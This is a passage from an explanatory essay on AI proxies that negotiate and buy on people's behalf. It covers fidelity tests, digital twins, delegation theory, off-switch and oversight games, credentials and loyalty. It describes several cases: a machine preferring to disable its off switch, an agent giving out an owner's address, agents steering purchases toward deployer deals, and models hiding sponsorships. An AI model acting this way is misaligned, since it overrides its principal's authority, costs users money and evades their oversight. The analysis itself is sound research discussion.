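- *Equivalence in each round*: whatever value one places on what comes next, a round with the substitute has the same expected value as a round with the person, under every mechanism in the class considered.
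- *Equivalence over the whole discussion*: from start to finish, the expected payoffs are the same.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that a clone is always equivalent in each round, and that a substitute equivalent in each round is also equivalent over the whole discussion. The reverse doesn't always hold. For example, a remark may have a part that affects the outcome and a part that doesn't, such as its spelling. If expected payoffs depend only on the first part, a substitute can choose the second arbitrarily and still be equivalent over the whole discussion without being a clone.

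They prefer this last standard as a definition of representation. Cloning demands too much, because Ruth doesn't need her proxy to reproduce her typing errors. Checking remarks one at a time can also demand too little, since a substitute that is slightly off in each round may end up a long way off after several. Their measure is

representativity = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃),

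where Q is a way of valuing outcomes and L is the size of the gap between the two expected values. Despite its name, lower is better, and zero means that the substitute is equivalent.

Because of the maximum, the result depends on which mechanisms one includes. A curt proxy may be equivalent to Ruth in a market where buyers respond only to the price, but not in one where they warm to a friendly seller. If the class includes every possible mechanism, equivalence in each round is the same as cloning. It seems to follow that nobody can certify a proxy as faithful in general. A certificate would have to name the kind of dealings it covers.

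Jarrett and colleagues' experiment used 1,662 debates with 2,290 participants. They trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. They gave each model the question, the participant's opinion on it, the draft statement, and what the same person had written in other debates. Training adjusted the model to make the person's real critique more probable. For testing they set aside 330 debates with 462 people, and no person or question appeared in both the training and test sets.

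One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The untrained 30-billion-parameter model, writing as that person, expressed doubt about having any wealth tax. After training, it wrote in support of the draft but warned against a tax so severe that people would leave. The smaller trained model wrote a polite but generic reply, expressing agreement and saying that the draft captured the nuances well.

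The trained models also led to better outcomes. People's estimated agreement with the final statement fell when untrained models wrote the critiques, but it fell little or not at all when trained models did, whether a model stood in for one member of the group or for all of them.

One reason for caution about this result is that another language model, not the participants, scored the agreement, although Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling something a representative. The substitutes also had an easy job in one respect, because each had just read the person's opinion on the question under debate and had to apply it to a draft. Ruth's proxy often has to guess a view that she never stated.

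A substitute can also look faithful because the person had little influence in the first place. Jarrett and colleagues had another model compare the final statements produced using substitutes with those produced from the real critiques. When one person had a substitute, even the small untrained model scored only 13% below the best possible result. When everyone had one, it scored 30% below. This is probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. If the mediator ignores Ruth's critiques, almost any substitute would lead to the same statement, and she might reasonably complain about how the mediation works.

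Jarrett and colleagues intended their models for simulation, so that people who design ways of making group decisions can test their designs cheaply. They explicitly don't recommend the models as substitutes for human accountability. The models learned to imitate people, including their biases, and were not trained to be accurate or open about what they were doing.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's Project Swap, a book exchange in September 2026, tested what a proxy can learn from a much shorter acquaintance. Its agents represented 201 employees on an open trading floor and knew each of them only from a chat of about five minutes. In Anthropic's earlier *Project Deal*, the agents' instructions also came from an interview.

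To measure how well the agents represented people, Anthropic asked the participants to rank ten books by interest and compared each person's ranking with the agent's. On average, the two rankings put the same book ahead in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where random guessing would give 22 or 23. Kendall's τ, a standard measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. If there are no ties, that is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

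Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, but an agent this accurate would still choose much worse than its principal. As a rough calculation, if people's tastes and the agents' estimates both follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.22 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of sin(π × 0.22 / 2), or about 0.34. An agent that could take its top-ranked book without haggling would then get its principal about 34% of the improvement over a random book that she would have got by choosing for herself. Better trading can't recover the rest, because the agent doesn't know which book to trade for.

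That fits Anthropic's main finding that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

The 61% might overstate what the agents learned from the chats. Colleagues at one company probably share some tastes, so an agent that ignored its chat and put the generally popular books first could beat random guessing. But 100% isn't a realistic target, because someone who ranked the same ten books again two weeks later would probably swap a few.

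Anthropic also tried different instructions and models. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report, says that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to see that everybody got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, without involving the participants again. Moving an agent from Haiku, the company's cheapest model, to the more powerful Opus improved its results by about 0.12, six times as much as ruthlessness had. The stronger model may have haggled better or understood more from the same five minutes.

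Someone in Ruth's position would probably do better to spend less effort telling the proxy to be tough and more telling it what she likes. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with stockbrokers and advisers, who must pass licensing exams, and suggest that agents may need certification and a test of whether they have understood the client. The book ranking is a reasonable model for such a test. Ruth and her proxy could each rank ten imaginary offers that differ in price, payment and pickup time, and she could check where the rankings differ before she lets it answer anyone.

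What she tells her proxy matters too. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues compared two ways of predicting people's choices on six large datasets from Amazon and Goodreads. One was *collaborative filtering*, the standard method behind recommendations, which finds patterns in what many users chose. The other was a language model with no special training, which read a user's past reviews and descriptions of the products. Collaborative filtering needed about a million recorded interactions to match the language model.

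Cruz and colleagues' explanation is that a click records one choice, whereas a review gives reasons that apply to many other products. If Ruth writes that she hates waiting in for people, her proxy learns something about how she would feel about any buyer who is vague about times. Similarly, Jarrett and colleagues found that their models benefited most from what the same person had written about other questions, and did much worse with only the person's age, income, voting record and similar details.

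Cruz and colleagues point out that preferences over individual items may not reveal a preference for variety or fairness across a set. For example, a proxy that correctly identifies a thriller as Ruth's favourite novel might still bring her six thrillers when she wants a mix of books.

### How well digital twins match people

Researchers have done larger tests with *digital twins*, which are models built to answer questions as one particular person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which predicted their answers to a long-running social survey. The predictions were right 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers, so the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves (0.69 /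 0.81).

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result. About 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions over several sessions. Their AI twins correctly predicted about 72% of their answers to questions held back for the test, while the people themselves gave the same answer about 82% of the time when asked again.

Comparing a twin with a person's own consistency is sensible, since nobody should expect software to predict Ruth's answers better than Ruth does, but the comparison doesn't show how easy the questions were. If 80 out of 100 sellers would refuse to let a buyer pay next week, a "twin" that always refuses is right about 80 of them without using any information about the individual sellers. In the study by Park and colleagues, models given only demographic facts scored 0.71, while the interview-based twins scored 0.85 on the same scale. The two-hour interview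 closed about half of the gap between the demographic guess and the person's own consistency.

The baseline therefore matters as much as the ceiling. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares twins with two simpler predictors, one that uses only the typical answer to each question and another that adds demographics. A twin that can't outperform these may still be useful for market research, but there is no special reason to let it speak for Ruth.

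*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) reports 19 studies on a panel of Americans and their digital twins. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than generic characters built from demographics alone, and the correlation between their answers and the people's was only about 0.2. The correlation improved when the twins had detailed personal information, so they captured a little about how one person differs from another.

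The twins in that study were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If the pattern holds for proxies that bargain, poorer and less educated people, who have the most to gain from a cheap representative, would tend to get less accurate proxies.

These findings don't transfer neatly to selling the bicycle, because answering a survey is a different task and some of the models studied are now old. A better model should infer more from the same interview, but not what the interview leaves out. People also changed nearly a fifth of their answers when retested within two weeks, some presumably through carelessness and some because they had changed their minds, which makes it harder for any proxy to represent them.

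### Preferences that form during an exchange

Burke complained that instructions settle a matter before anyone has discussed it. A proxy can face a similar problem even when it has all the available information about its principal. Ruth may not know how much she minds a late pickup until a buyer proposes one. Perhaps she has no preference until then, and forms one while typing the reply. If so, a proxy given a full description of Ruth on Friday would still have no preference about late pickups to copy, and a longer interview wouldn't have helped.

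One possible reply draws on the model of Jarrett and colleagues. A policy is a way of responding to every state, including states nobody foresaw, rather than a list of opinions. Their participants, for example, were reacting to drafts they had never seen. Ruth can have a settled way of responding to buyers even if she has no view yet about this one, so a proxy that had learned her policy would react to the late pickup as she would have.

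This works if her way of responding is settled. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. This kind of work involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure. Anthropic randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with it 86% of the time.

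Because the assignment was random, the match can't have come from the agent guessing what the analysts already wanted. Many of them would apparently have chosen differently if the agent had favoured something else. So what one of these analysts would choose on her own may differ from anything she did in the trial, or there may be no definite answer.

The trial doesn't establish that the analysts' preferences changed. Some may have deferred to the agent despite holding a different opinion, or never formed one because its suggestion was good enough. In each of these cases, the recorded choice is a poor guide to what the person wanted, and a proxy usually has to learn from recorded choices. The trial also differs from Ruth's situation because the analysts were influenced by their own assistant, while she would be hearing from a buyer.

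The objection seems weak for simple bargaining and stronger when people might learn what they want from the conversation itself. Ruth knew before she advertised the bicycle that she would rather have $260 than $215, and no conversation is likely to change that. But someone discussing a job might realize while talking to her future manager that she cares more about which team she joins than about the salary. If her proxy had that conversation for her, it could get her an excellent salary without her learning this, and she would be no wiser the next time.

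One remedy is to let the proxy explore and bring back a draft, as the mediator did in the debates, so that Ruth can react before anything is final. That restores some of what she lost by staying at home, but she would be reacting to the proxy's description of the offers. If the proxy presents the commuter's $260 as the obvious choice, the analysts' behaviour suggests she will probably agree.

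## What a proxy may decide, when it must ask, and how others can check its authority

Suppose Ruth accepts the commuter's $260 because her proxy presented it as the obvious choice. She had the right to refuse, but the proxy chose which offer to put first and what to leave out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Ruth kept formal authority over the sale, but the proxy had most of the real authority.

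### How a proxy gains real authority

Aghion and Tirole's model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose a project. With probability E, the boss learns enough to judge the projects herself, and she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who has found a project to recommend with probability e. He recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher when their interests match better. She accepts, because a blind choice could be much worse. Leaving aside the effort of learning about the projects, her expected gain is

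E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

Suppose Ruth examines one in ten of her proxy's proposals closely enough to form her own view (E = 0.1), the proxy has something to propose 90% of the time (e = 0.9), and α is 0.8. Then the proxy's choice goes through 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), although Ruth could have overruled it each time.

She would gain from looking more often, at a rate of (1 − eα)B, which is 0.28B here. If the proxy improves, so that e is 0.99 and α is 0.95, the rate falls to about 0.06B, and it makes sense for her to look less. So people can reasonably hand over real authority because the proxy is usually right, but it still has that authority when it is wrong.

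Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before they get involved, and then have to approve it because they have no time to investigate. A proxy that tells Ruth about an offer four minutes before it expires puts her in the same position, even if nobody planned it.

In their model, giving up formal authority also has a benefit, because a subordinate who knows that the boss can't overrule him works harder to find good projects. This probably carries over poorly to software, since overruling Ruth's proxy one week won't make it search less thoroughly the next. She therefore has little reason to give up any formal right, but she will find it hard to keep enough of the real authority without doing all the work herself.

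### What to put in a mandate

Besides setting a goal, scope, limits and duration, a mandate should separate the decisions that the proxy makes alone from those it must bring to Ruth. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list features of a task that should affect how much freedom an AI gets. They include how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can undo the result, how easily somebody can check it, how much private information it needs, and how far success is a matter of taste. Ruth's mandate might look like this:

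| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the tyres | The proxy | It can correct a mistake in the next message |
| Refuse an offer under $200 | The proxy | Ruth has already settled the answer |
| Choose between the student and the workshop | Ruth | It depends on what she cares about |
| Give out her address | Ruth | Nobody can take it back |
| Sell her other bicycle | Ruth, with a new mandate | It is outside the scope |

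Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant a permission only when the agent needs it and end it when the task is done. They also want permissions to be limited to particular operations. For example, Ruth might let her proxy see whether she is free on Saturday without letting it read the rest of her calendar. But the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has no built-in way to grant only part of a tool's powers, so she may set limits that the system doesn't enforce.

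No mandate covers everything, so a proxy also needs to recognise when to ask before doing something that seems to be permitted. Management theorists use the term *zone of indifference* for the range of orders that an employee carries out without thinking about them. According to Tomašev and colleagues, this zone includes nearly every request that doesn't trigger a safety filter in current AI systems. A filter for harmful requests would have done little to help Matt Robb, because giving a buyer a pickup address is normally harmless.

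Writing a table like Ruth's also takes time. Tomašev and colleagues note that for small, predictable tasks, the overhead of careful delegation can exceed the task's value. Most people selling a $20 lamp will presumably accept whatever default mandate the deployer offers, which means the deployer also has considerable authority.

### How much freedom to give a biased proxy

Ruth may know that her proxy is biased in one direction. Suppose it can spend up to $100 to promote her advertisement. The right amount depends on how many people nearby want a bicycle, which the proxy can see and Ruth can't. The deployer earns a share of the advertising money, and the proxy always aims to spend $20 more than is best for her.

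The economist Bengt Holmström set out this kind of problem in 1977. Actions are measured in units of $100, and the right action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The proxy knows the right action but prefers one that is higher by b, here 0.2. Ruth's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen action and the right one, so doubling the gap quadruples her loss. She can't pay the proxy to behave differently, so she can only restrict which actions it may choose.

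If she *never delegates*, her best choice is 0.5. Her average loss is the variance of a uniform distribution, 1/12, or 0.083.

If she gives the proxy *full freedom*, it is always too high by b, so her loss is b², or 0.040.

If she sets a *cap* at 1 − b, or 0.8, there are two cases. When the right action is below 1 − 2b, or 0.6, the proxy gets its way and is too high by b. When the right action is above 0.6, the proxy stops at the cap, and its error runs from b too high to b too low. The average loss is

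(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

which is 0.029. Taking square roots, the typical error is about $29 if Ruth decides alone, $20 if the proxy decides freely and $17 with the cap.

The cap is 0.8 because it matters only when the right action is between 0.6 and 1, and the average right action in those cases is 0.8. A cap of 0.7 would be too low, because it would matter from 0.5 to 1, where the average right action is 0.75. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a more general version of the problem. It also reports Holmström's proof that, under these assumptions, a single unbroken range of permitted actions does at least as well as any more complicated set.

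The value of a cap depends on the bias:

| Bias b | Never delegate | Full freedom | Best cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

With a bias of 0.3 or 0.4, Ruth does better by guessing than by giving the proxy full freedom, but she does better still with a capped proxy. With a bias of 0.5, the best cap is also 0.5, and the capped proxy does no better than her guess.

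The cap leaves most of the bias in place. With b at 0.2, the proxy overspends by the full $20 on 60% of occasions without reaching the limit. Ruth could look through a year of records, find no breach of the mandate, and wrongly conclude that the proxy had been spending her money as she would have wanted.

In Holmström's model, Ruth has to know the bias to calculate the cap, but a deployer is unlikely to publish that bias. Tanner's *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (2018) shows that if large errors hurt the principal disproportionately enough, she should still set the same cap whatever type of agent she might be dealing with. A single range isn't always best, but Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008) shows that it is when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

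The model also assumes that the proxy doesn't have to investigate to get its knowledge. In Ball and Gao's version, the agent must choose how hard to investigate. The principal may then want to forbid actions close to the one an uninformed agent would pick, as well as the top of the range. If Ruth's proxy knew nothing about the market, it would spend $70, which is $20 more than the average right amount. She might forbid anything between $60 and $80, so that the proxy can't settle for $70 and has more reason to find out whether the market is busy or quiet. This would work only if the way the deployer built the proxy made it investigate harder when its safe option was removed.

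Many decisions don't lie on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, no spending cap would have protected Robb's address. Ruth also sets her limits in advance and gives no further instructions, whereas a real proxy can send her a message.

### When a proxy should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it, which for a proxy amounts to asking.

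Suppose a buyer wants Ruth to hold the bicycle until payday. The proxy thinks that agreeing is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Refusing is worth 0. If the proxy agrees without asking, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If it asks a Ruth who always judges correctly, she approves the good deals and stops the bad ones, which is worth 8. If she errs at rate e in both directions, asking is worth

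0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e,

less the cost c of interrupting her. The proxy should ask if 8 − 12e − c is more than 4. If interruptions cost nothing, it should ask as long as she errs less than a third of the time. If an interruption costs 1, she must err less than a quarter of the time, and if it costs 4 or more, even a perfect judge isn't worth disturbing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a person who always chooses what is best for her. Waiting for her decision is never worse than acting, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. But if the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as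 a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the human makes mistakes, the machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

These results are less reassuring when the user is busy or careless, as most users of a proxy will sometimes be. If Ruth approves every request by reflex, asking her is worth 4 − c, which is what the proxy would have achieved alone, minus c for the interruption. She will also be on record as having approved the bad deals. If she refuses everything to make the messages stop, asking is worth −c, and she loses all the good deals.

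Ruth's error rate probably depends on how often the proxy asks her. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, and Tomašev and colleagues worry, as Meta's executives do, that people stop paying attention when requests come too often. Suppose Ruth errs on 5% of questions when she gets two a day and on 35% when she gets forty. At two a day, a question is worth 7.4 before subtracting anything for the interruption. At forty, it is worth 3.8, which is less than the 4 from never asking. Asking about everything can therefore leave her worse off than never asking, and the remedy is to save questions for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

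It also helps to make questions easy to dismiss. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of asking, which the pair incur with every question, from the cost of overseeing, which they incur only when the person steps in. Suppose the proxy notices something odd about a buyer. A message costs Ruth $2 worth of attention, looking into the matter costs another $5, and stopping a bad sale saves her $60. Most of the time she can glance at the buyer's name and dismiss the message, so she loses only the $2. The proxy should ask if the chance that she knows something that would make her stop the sale is above 2/55, or about 4%.

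A proxy that gets better at its job will ask less. Suppose it learns enough about buyers that its deals are good 95% of the time instead of 80%. Acting alone is now worth 8.5, and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. If Ruth errs 10% of the time, asking her used to be worth 6.8, against 4 for acting alone. Asking is now worth 8.45, against 8.5, so the proxy stops asking her, although her judgement is as good as before. This is the right outcome if the proxy is that reliable. But AI models tend to be overconfident, as Tomašev and colleagues note. If the proxy puts its success rate at 95% when it is still 80%, it loses an average of 2.8 per decision by not asking Ruth, and it stops receiving the corrections that would have exposed the mistake.

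A proxy can also be underconfident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is no longer useful.

A proxy may also be able to find out what Ruth wants without asking her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves, that if a machine can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the off switch, learn, and then decide. Ruth's proxy might learn more from ten years of her email than from a hurried yes on her phone, and might even choose better as a result. But it would then be deciding matters on which she expected to have a say, so a mandate that requires the proxy to ask should apply even when the proxy thinks it can guess the answer.

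In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an AI that learns when to ask and a person who learns when to oversee it. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can change the action only if the AI asks while she is overseeing. They prove that, under certain conditions on the two sides' incentives, whenever the AI gains by acting more independently, the person is no worse off. They intend designers to build those conditions into the system, for example by choosing the penalties for unsafe actions and for asking.

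In the first test, the AI had to cross a grid containing lava that was not there during its training. The simulated overseer knew nothing about the goal and, when consulted, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The AI learned to ask near lava, the overseer learned to watch closely there, and together they finished the task without a violation. So an overseer can be useful without understanding the whole job. In the main test, which used everyday tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, a second language model played the human. It learned when to watch closely, which is some evidence that the scheme works, but the test didn't show how a person tired of notifications would behave. The game also gives the person no way to interrupt an AI that chooses to act, so oversight depends entirely on the AI's willingness to ask.

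### When a misaligned proxy is worth using

Ruth can limit a biased proxy and require it to ask her, but she might wonder whether to use it at all. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) find in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the answer depends greatly on whether she hands over every decision or only one kind.

To be willing to hand over every possible decision, Ruth would need what they call *total trust*, even if the proxy wanted exactly what she wanted. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

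E[X | the proxy expects X to be at least t] ≥ t.

If she learned that the proxy expected a plan to bring in at least $250, she would have to expect at least $250 herself, and she would have to trust it in the same way about her health and her friends. The standard is higher if the proxy's aims may differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues prove that whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning what the proxy believed and wanted, the proxy would have to share that preference. Few human representatives would meet this standard, and relatives who have to guess a patient's wishes certainly would not.

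To delegate a single kind of decision, she needs only to expect better results with the proxy than without it. The proxy might know more than she does, or it might have greater *reach*, meaning access to opportunities she doesn't have. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate reach with boxes. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. Under that rule, the three boxes Alice can reach are worth 2, 0 and 0 on average. Bob can reach those three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If each is given a random box from those they can reach, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.90. Even if Bob kept a fee of 1.20 that Alice would prefer not to pay, she would still do slightly better by sending him.

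Ruth's proxy can similarly deal with forty buyers while she sleeps. Even if it wastes $20 on advertising, she may make more than she would have from the three people who happened to phone. But a proxy that can also move money between her accounts can make expensive mistakes that it couldn't make if it could only send messages.

The argument supports narrow mandates, but Ruth still has to estimate how far her proxy's aims differ from hers, how accurate it is and how much it can affect. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning these by experience when the stakes are low and the decision comes up often, but caution that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Learning by experience might work for her weekly groceries, but most people sell a house too rarely to learn much about a proxy from the last sale.

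### How a counterparty can check

Daniel needs some of this information too. When a message arrives from an AI that claims to be selling Ruth's bicycle, his proxy has to find out whether the AI represents a real seller, whether she has authorised the sale, and whether she has since changed her mind.

Many people's proxies run on the same model, so the model's name doesn't identify Ruth's proxy. Chan and colleagues propose an *agent ID* for each *instance*, which is one running copy with its own user, tools and history. *Identity binding* links the instance to a person or company that can answer for it. The link needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could confirm that the ID is linked to a real person and reveal Ruth's name only if, say, a court needed it. This keeps her name from strangers, although an intermediary that holds many names is an attractive target for thieves.

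A *credential* adds a digitally signed claim about what the instance may do. Ruth's phone holds a secret number called a private key, and anyone can look up the matching public key. Her phone uses the private key to sign a statement such as "this proxy may sell one bicycle until Sunday night". Daniel's proxy can then use the public key to check that the signature came from Ruth's private key and that nobody has altered the statement since. Tomašev and colleagues describe credentials that an agent can narrow before passing them on. For example, Ruth's proxy could give a shipping AI a version that covers only the parcel's dimensions.

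Other credentials certify how an agent behaves, for example that it deletes confidential information after use. These are only as reliable as their issuer. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. One researcher found that sites TRUSTe had certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from certification.

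In AP2, a payment protocol for AI agents, a *payment mandate* is a signed authorisation to spend money on someone's behalf, which is narrower than a mandate in the general sense. It limits how much Daniel can lose and leaves a record that he can't plausibly disown. The limit works best if the payment service checks it too, since proxies don't always keep to the limits in their instructions. Tomašev and colleagues also note that AP2 doesn't check whether the seller did what she promised, hold the money until she has done it, or offer a way to get a payment back.

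Ruth must also be able to cancel her proxy's authority. Ferreira distinguishes revoking a mandate, which ends an agent's right to act for someone, from shutting the agent down. Ruth can revoke the mandate, but the deployer may be the only one who can shut the agent down. Revocation helps Daniel only if his proxy checks a current list of cancelled credentials before it agrees to anything. A credential that expires after an hour reduces the risk, because old copies soon stop working even if Ruth forgets to cancel it.

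When a mistake gets past all of this, a *rollback* may be able to undo it. Aghion and Tirole described a similar arrangement in companies, in which a subordinate acts without approval and the boss steps in later, at some loss, if the harm is large enough. In the example of the buyer who wants to pay on payday, suppose Ruth notices every bad deal and can reverse it, losing 5 instead of 20. Acting first is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Asking her first is worth 6.3 if she errs 10% of the time and an interruption lowers the value by 0.5. So the proxy should go ahead when an action can be reversed at a small loss, as long as she reliably notices mistakes. If she notices only half of the bad deals, the value of acting first falls to 5.5 and asking is better.

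Chan and colleagues point out that rollbacks can also give developers and users less reason to supervise an agent, if somebody else pays to undo its mistakes. Sellers may resist rollbacks too, since it is hard to plan around a sale that the buyer's proxy can cancel.

### One sale, step by step

Here is how Ruth's sale to Daniel might work with these tools. It is an illustration, not a description of an existing service.

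1. On Friday, Daniel approves a payment mandate on his phone. It covers one used commuter bicycle, for at most $280, until Sunday night. Ruth signs a credential that lets her proxy sell one bicycle by the same deadline. She leaves out her $200 floor, because a buyer who saw it would offer $200.
2. The two proxies exchange IDs and credentials. Each checks the other's signature, expiry date and revocation status, and an identity service confirms that a real person stands behind each ID.
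3. The proxies agree on $240. A separate program that holds Ruth's floor confirms that the price is high enough, and both proxies sign the terms, including the bicycle's serial number and a pickup time.
4. Ruth's proxy asks her for permission to give out the address. She says yes.
5. Daniel's proxy sends the signed terms and the payment mandate to a payment service. The service checks that $240 is within the limit and that nobody has already used or revoked the mandate. It then passes the money to an escrow company, which holds it until the handover.
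6. On Saturday, Daniel collects the bicycle and confirms on his phone that it matches the description. The escrow company pays Ruth.

With these checks, a stranger can't easily pose as Ruth's proxy, Daniel can't lose more than $280, and neither Ruth nor Daniel can credibly deny having authorised a deal.

But suppose Daniel wanted the bicycle for his daughter, who is much shorter than he is. He mentioned her once, in a conversation about her new job, and typed only "commuter bike, $280 at most" when he set up the search. His proxy bought a frame that would fit Daniel. Every signature is valid and the price is within the limit. But the payment mandate proves only that somebody with access to Daniel's key approved its text, not that he read it carefully, that it expressed what he wanted, or that his proxy understood what he meant.

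Others also can't tell from the credentials whether somebody has tricked the proxy. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider gets a program to misuse permissions it really has. Muse's case didn't require an outsider with bad intentions. Muse had real access to Robb's account, so a buyer who checked its authority would presumably have found everything in order and still received the address.

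A certificate could show how well a proxy did on a test of its principal's preferences. Daniel might find that useful before he sends his proxy out, if the test covered frame sizes. Ruth has little reason to ask for it, because she needs to know that the sale will be binding, and a buyer's proxy that misunderstands its principal may even pay her more.

The rollback may not help Daniel either. If its terms cover only fraud, malfunctions and bicycles that don't match their description, he has no claim, because the bicycle matches the advertisement. He will then have to ask Ruth to take it back, or have his proxy sell it.

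## Loyalty to the principal and duties to everyone else

*Loyalty* means putting the principal's interests ahead of those of the deployer, the counterparty and the proxy itself. It differs from fidelity, which Daniel's proxy failed at when it misunderstood what he wanted and bought a frame that was too big for his daughter. If the proxy had bought the same frame because its deployer earned a commission on the sale, that would have been a failure of loyalty. Daniel would have had the same useless bicycle either way, and he probably couldn't have told which failure had caused it.

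### The lower offer

Riedl and Desai give an example in which an agent fails only in its loyalty. A user asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, and pays $450 because its deployer has a deal with the first seller. The user gets what she asked for, within her limit, and never learns of the lower offer.

This purchase would pass nearly any check on the agent's authority. It might also pass a test of fidelity, because the user would accept the $450 offer if somebody showed it to her. The purchase fails that test only if the tester knows about the $425 offer, so the user can't judge her agent's loyalty from what the agent shows her.

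The agent's conduct may also look fine by the standard AI companies mostly train their models to meet, which is to be helpful, honest and harmless. The agent was helpful, it needn't have said anything false, and the user noticed no harm. Agency law still counts the lost $25 as a harm, because the benefits of an agent's work belong to the principal. If a human agent sets out to buy widgets for $10,000, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference, he has breached his duty to his client, even though she got the widgets at the price she expected.

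Good conduct can even cause disloyalty. In another version of the example, the agent chooses the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent's developer trained into it. The user might admire this choice, but she didn't agree to pay extra for it.

Being able to predict the principal's choices doesn't make a proxy loyal either. A proxy that predicts Ruth's accurately will also predict that she will stop looking once she has seen a price under $500.

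An auditor can test a proxy's loyalty by keeping the user's wishes and the offers the same and changing only who pays the deployer. Suppose the auditor runs a proxy 1,000 times on a choice between identical items priced at $450 and $425. The proxy mistakenly picks the $450 item in 2% of runs when there is no commission, but the rate rises to 30% when that item's seller pays one. The commission then costs the average user 0.28 × $25, or $7 per purchase. Ruth couldn't discover this from her own purchases, but a regulator or a consumer magazine could by running this test.

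Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models for this kind of behaviour. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. They also promoted payday loans when instructed to. Deployers can apparently make a proxy disloyal just by telling it to be, though the study doesn't show how many do.

Under the Restatement, a conflict of interest isn't a breach if the principal consents to it after the agent discloses the facts that would reasonably affect her judgement. If the deployer gave Ruth a notice reading "we earn a commission from these three shops and list them first", she could consent to the arrangement. A sentence deep in the terms of service is a much weaker disclosure, since the deployer knows hardly anyone will read it.

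### Who shapes one proxy

Cheong and colleagues' doubt about whether an AI has a single principal matters most for loyalty. Other people can bribe or persuade a human agent, but they can't rewrite her thoughts. Several companies, as well as strangers, can do something like that to an AI agent.

| Who | How they shape Ruth's proxy | What Ruth can see of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company that trains the model | Rewards some kinds of answer over others | Almost nothing |
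| The company that hosts it | Filters requests, or gives cheaper accounts less computing power | Perhaps worse results |
| The deployer | Writes standing instructions and chooses the tools | Usually nothing |
| A tool provider | Decides which listings a search returns, and in what order | What the proxy passes on |
| Ruth | Writes the mandate and answers questions | Everything she wrote |
| Daniel's proxy | Sends messages that Ruth's proxy has to read | The messages, if she opens the log |

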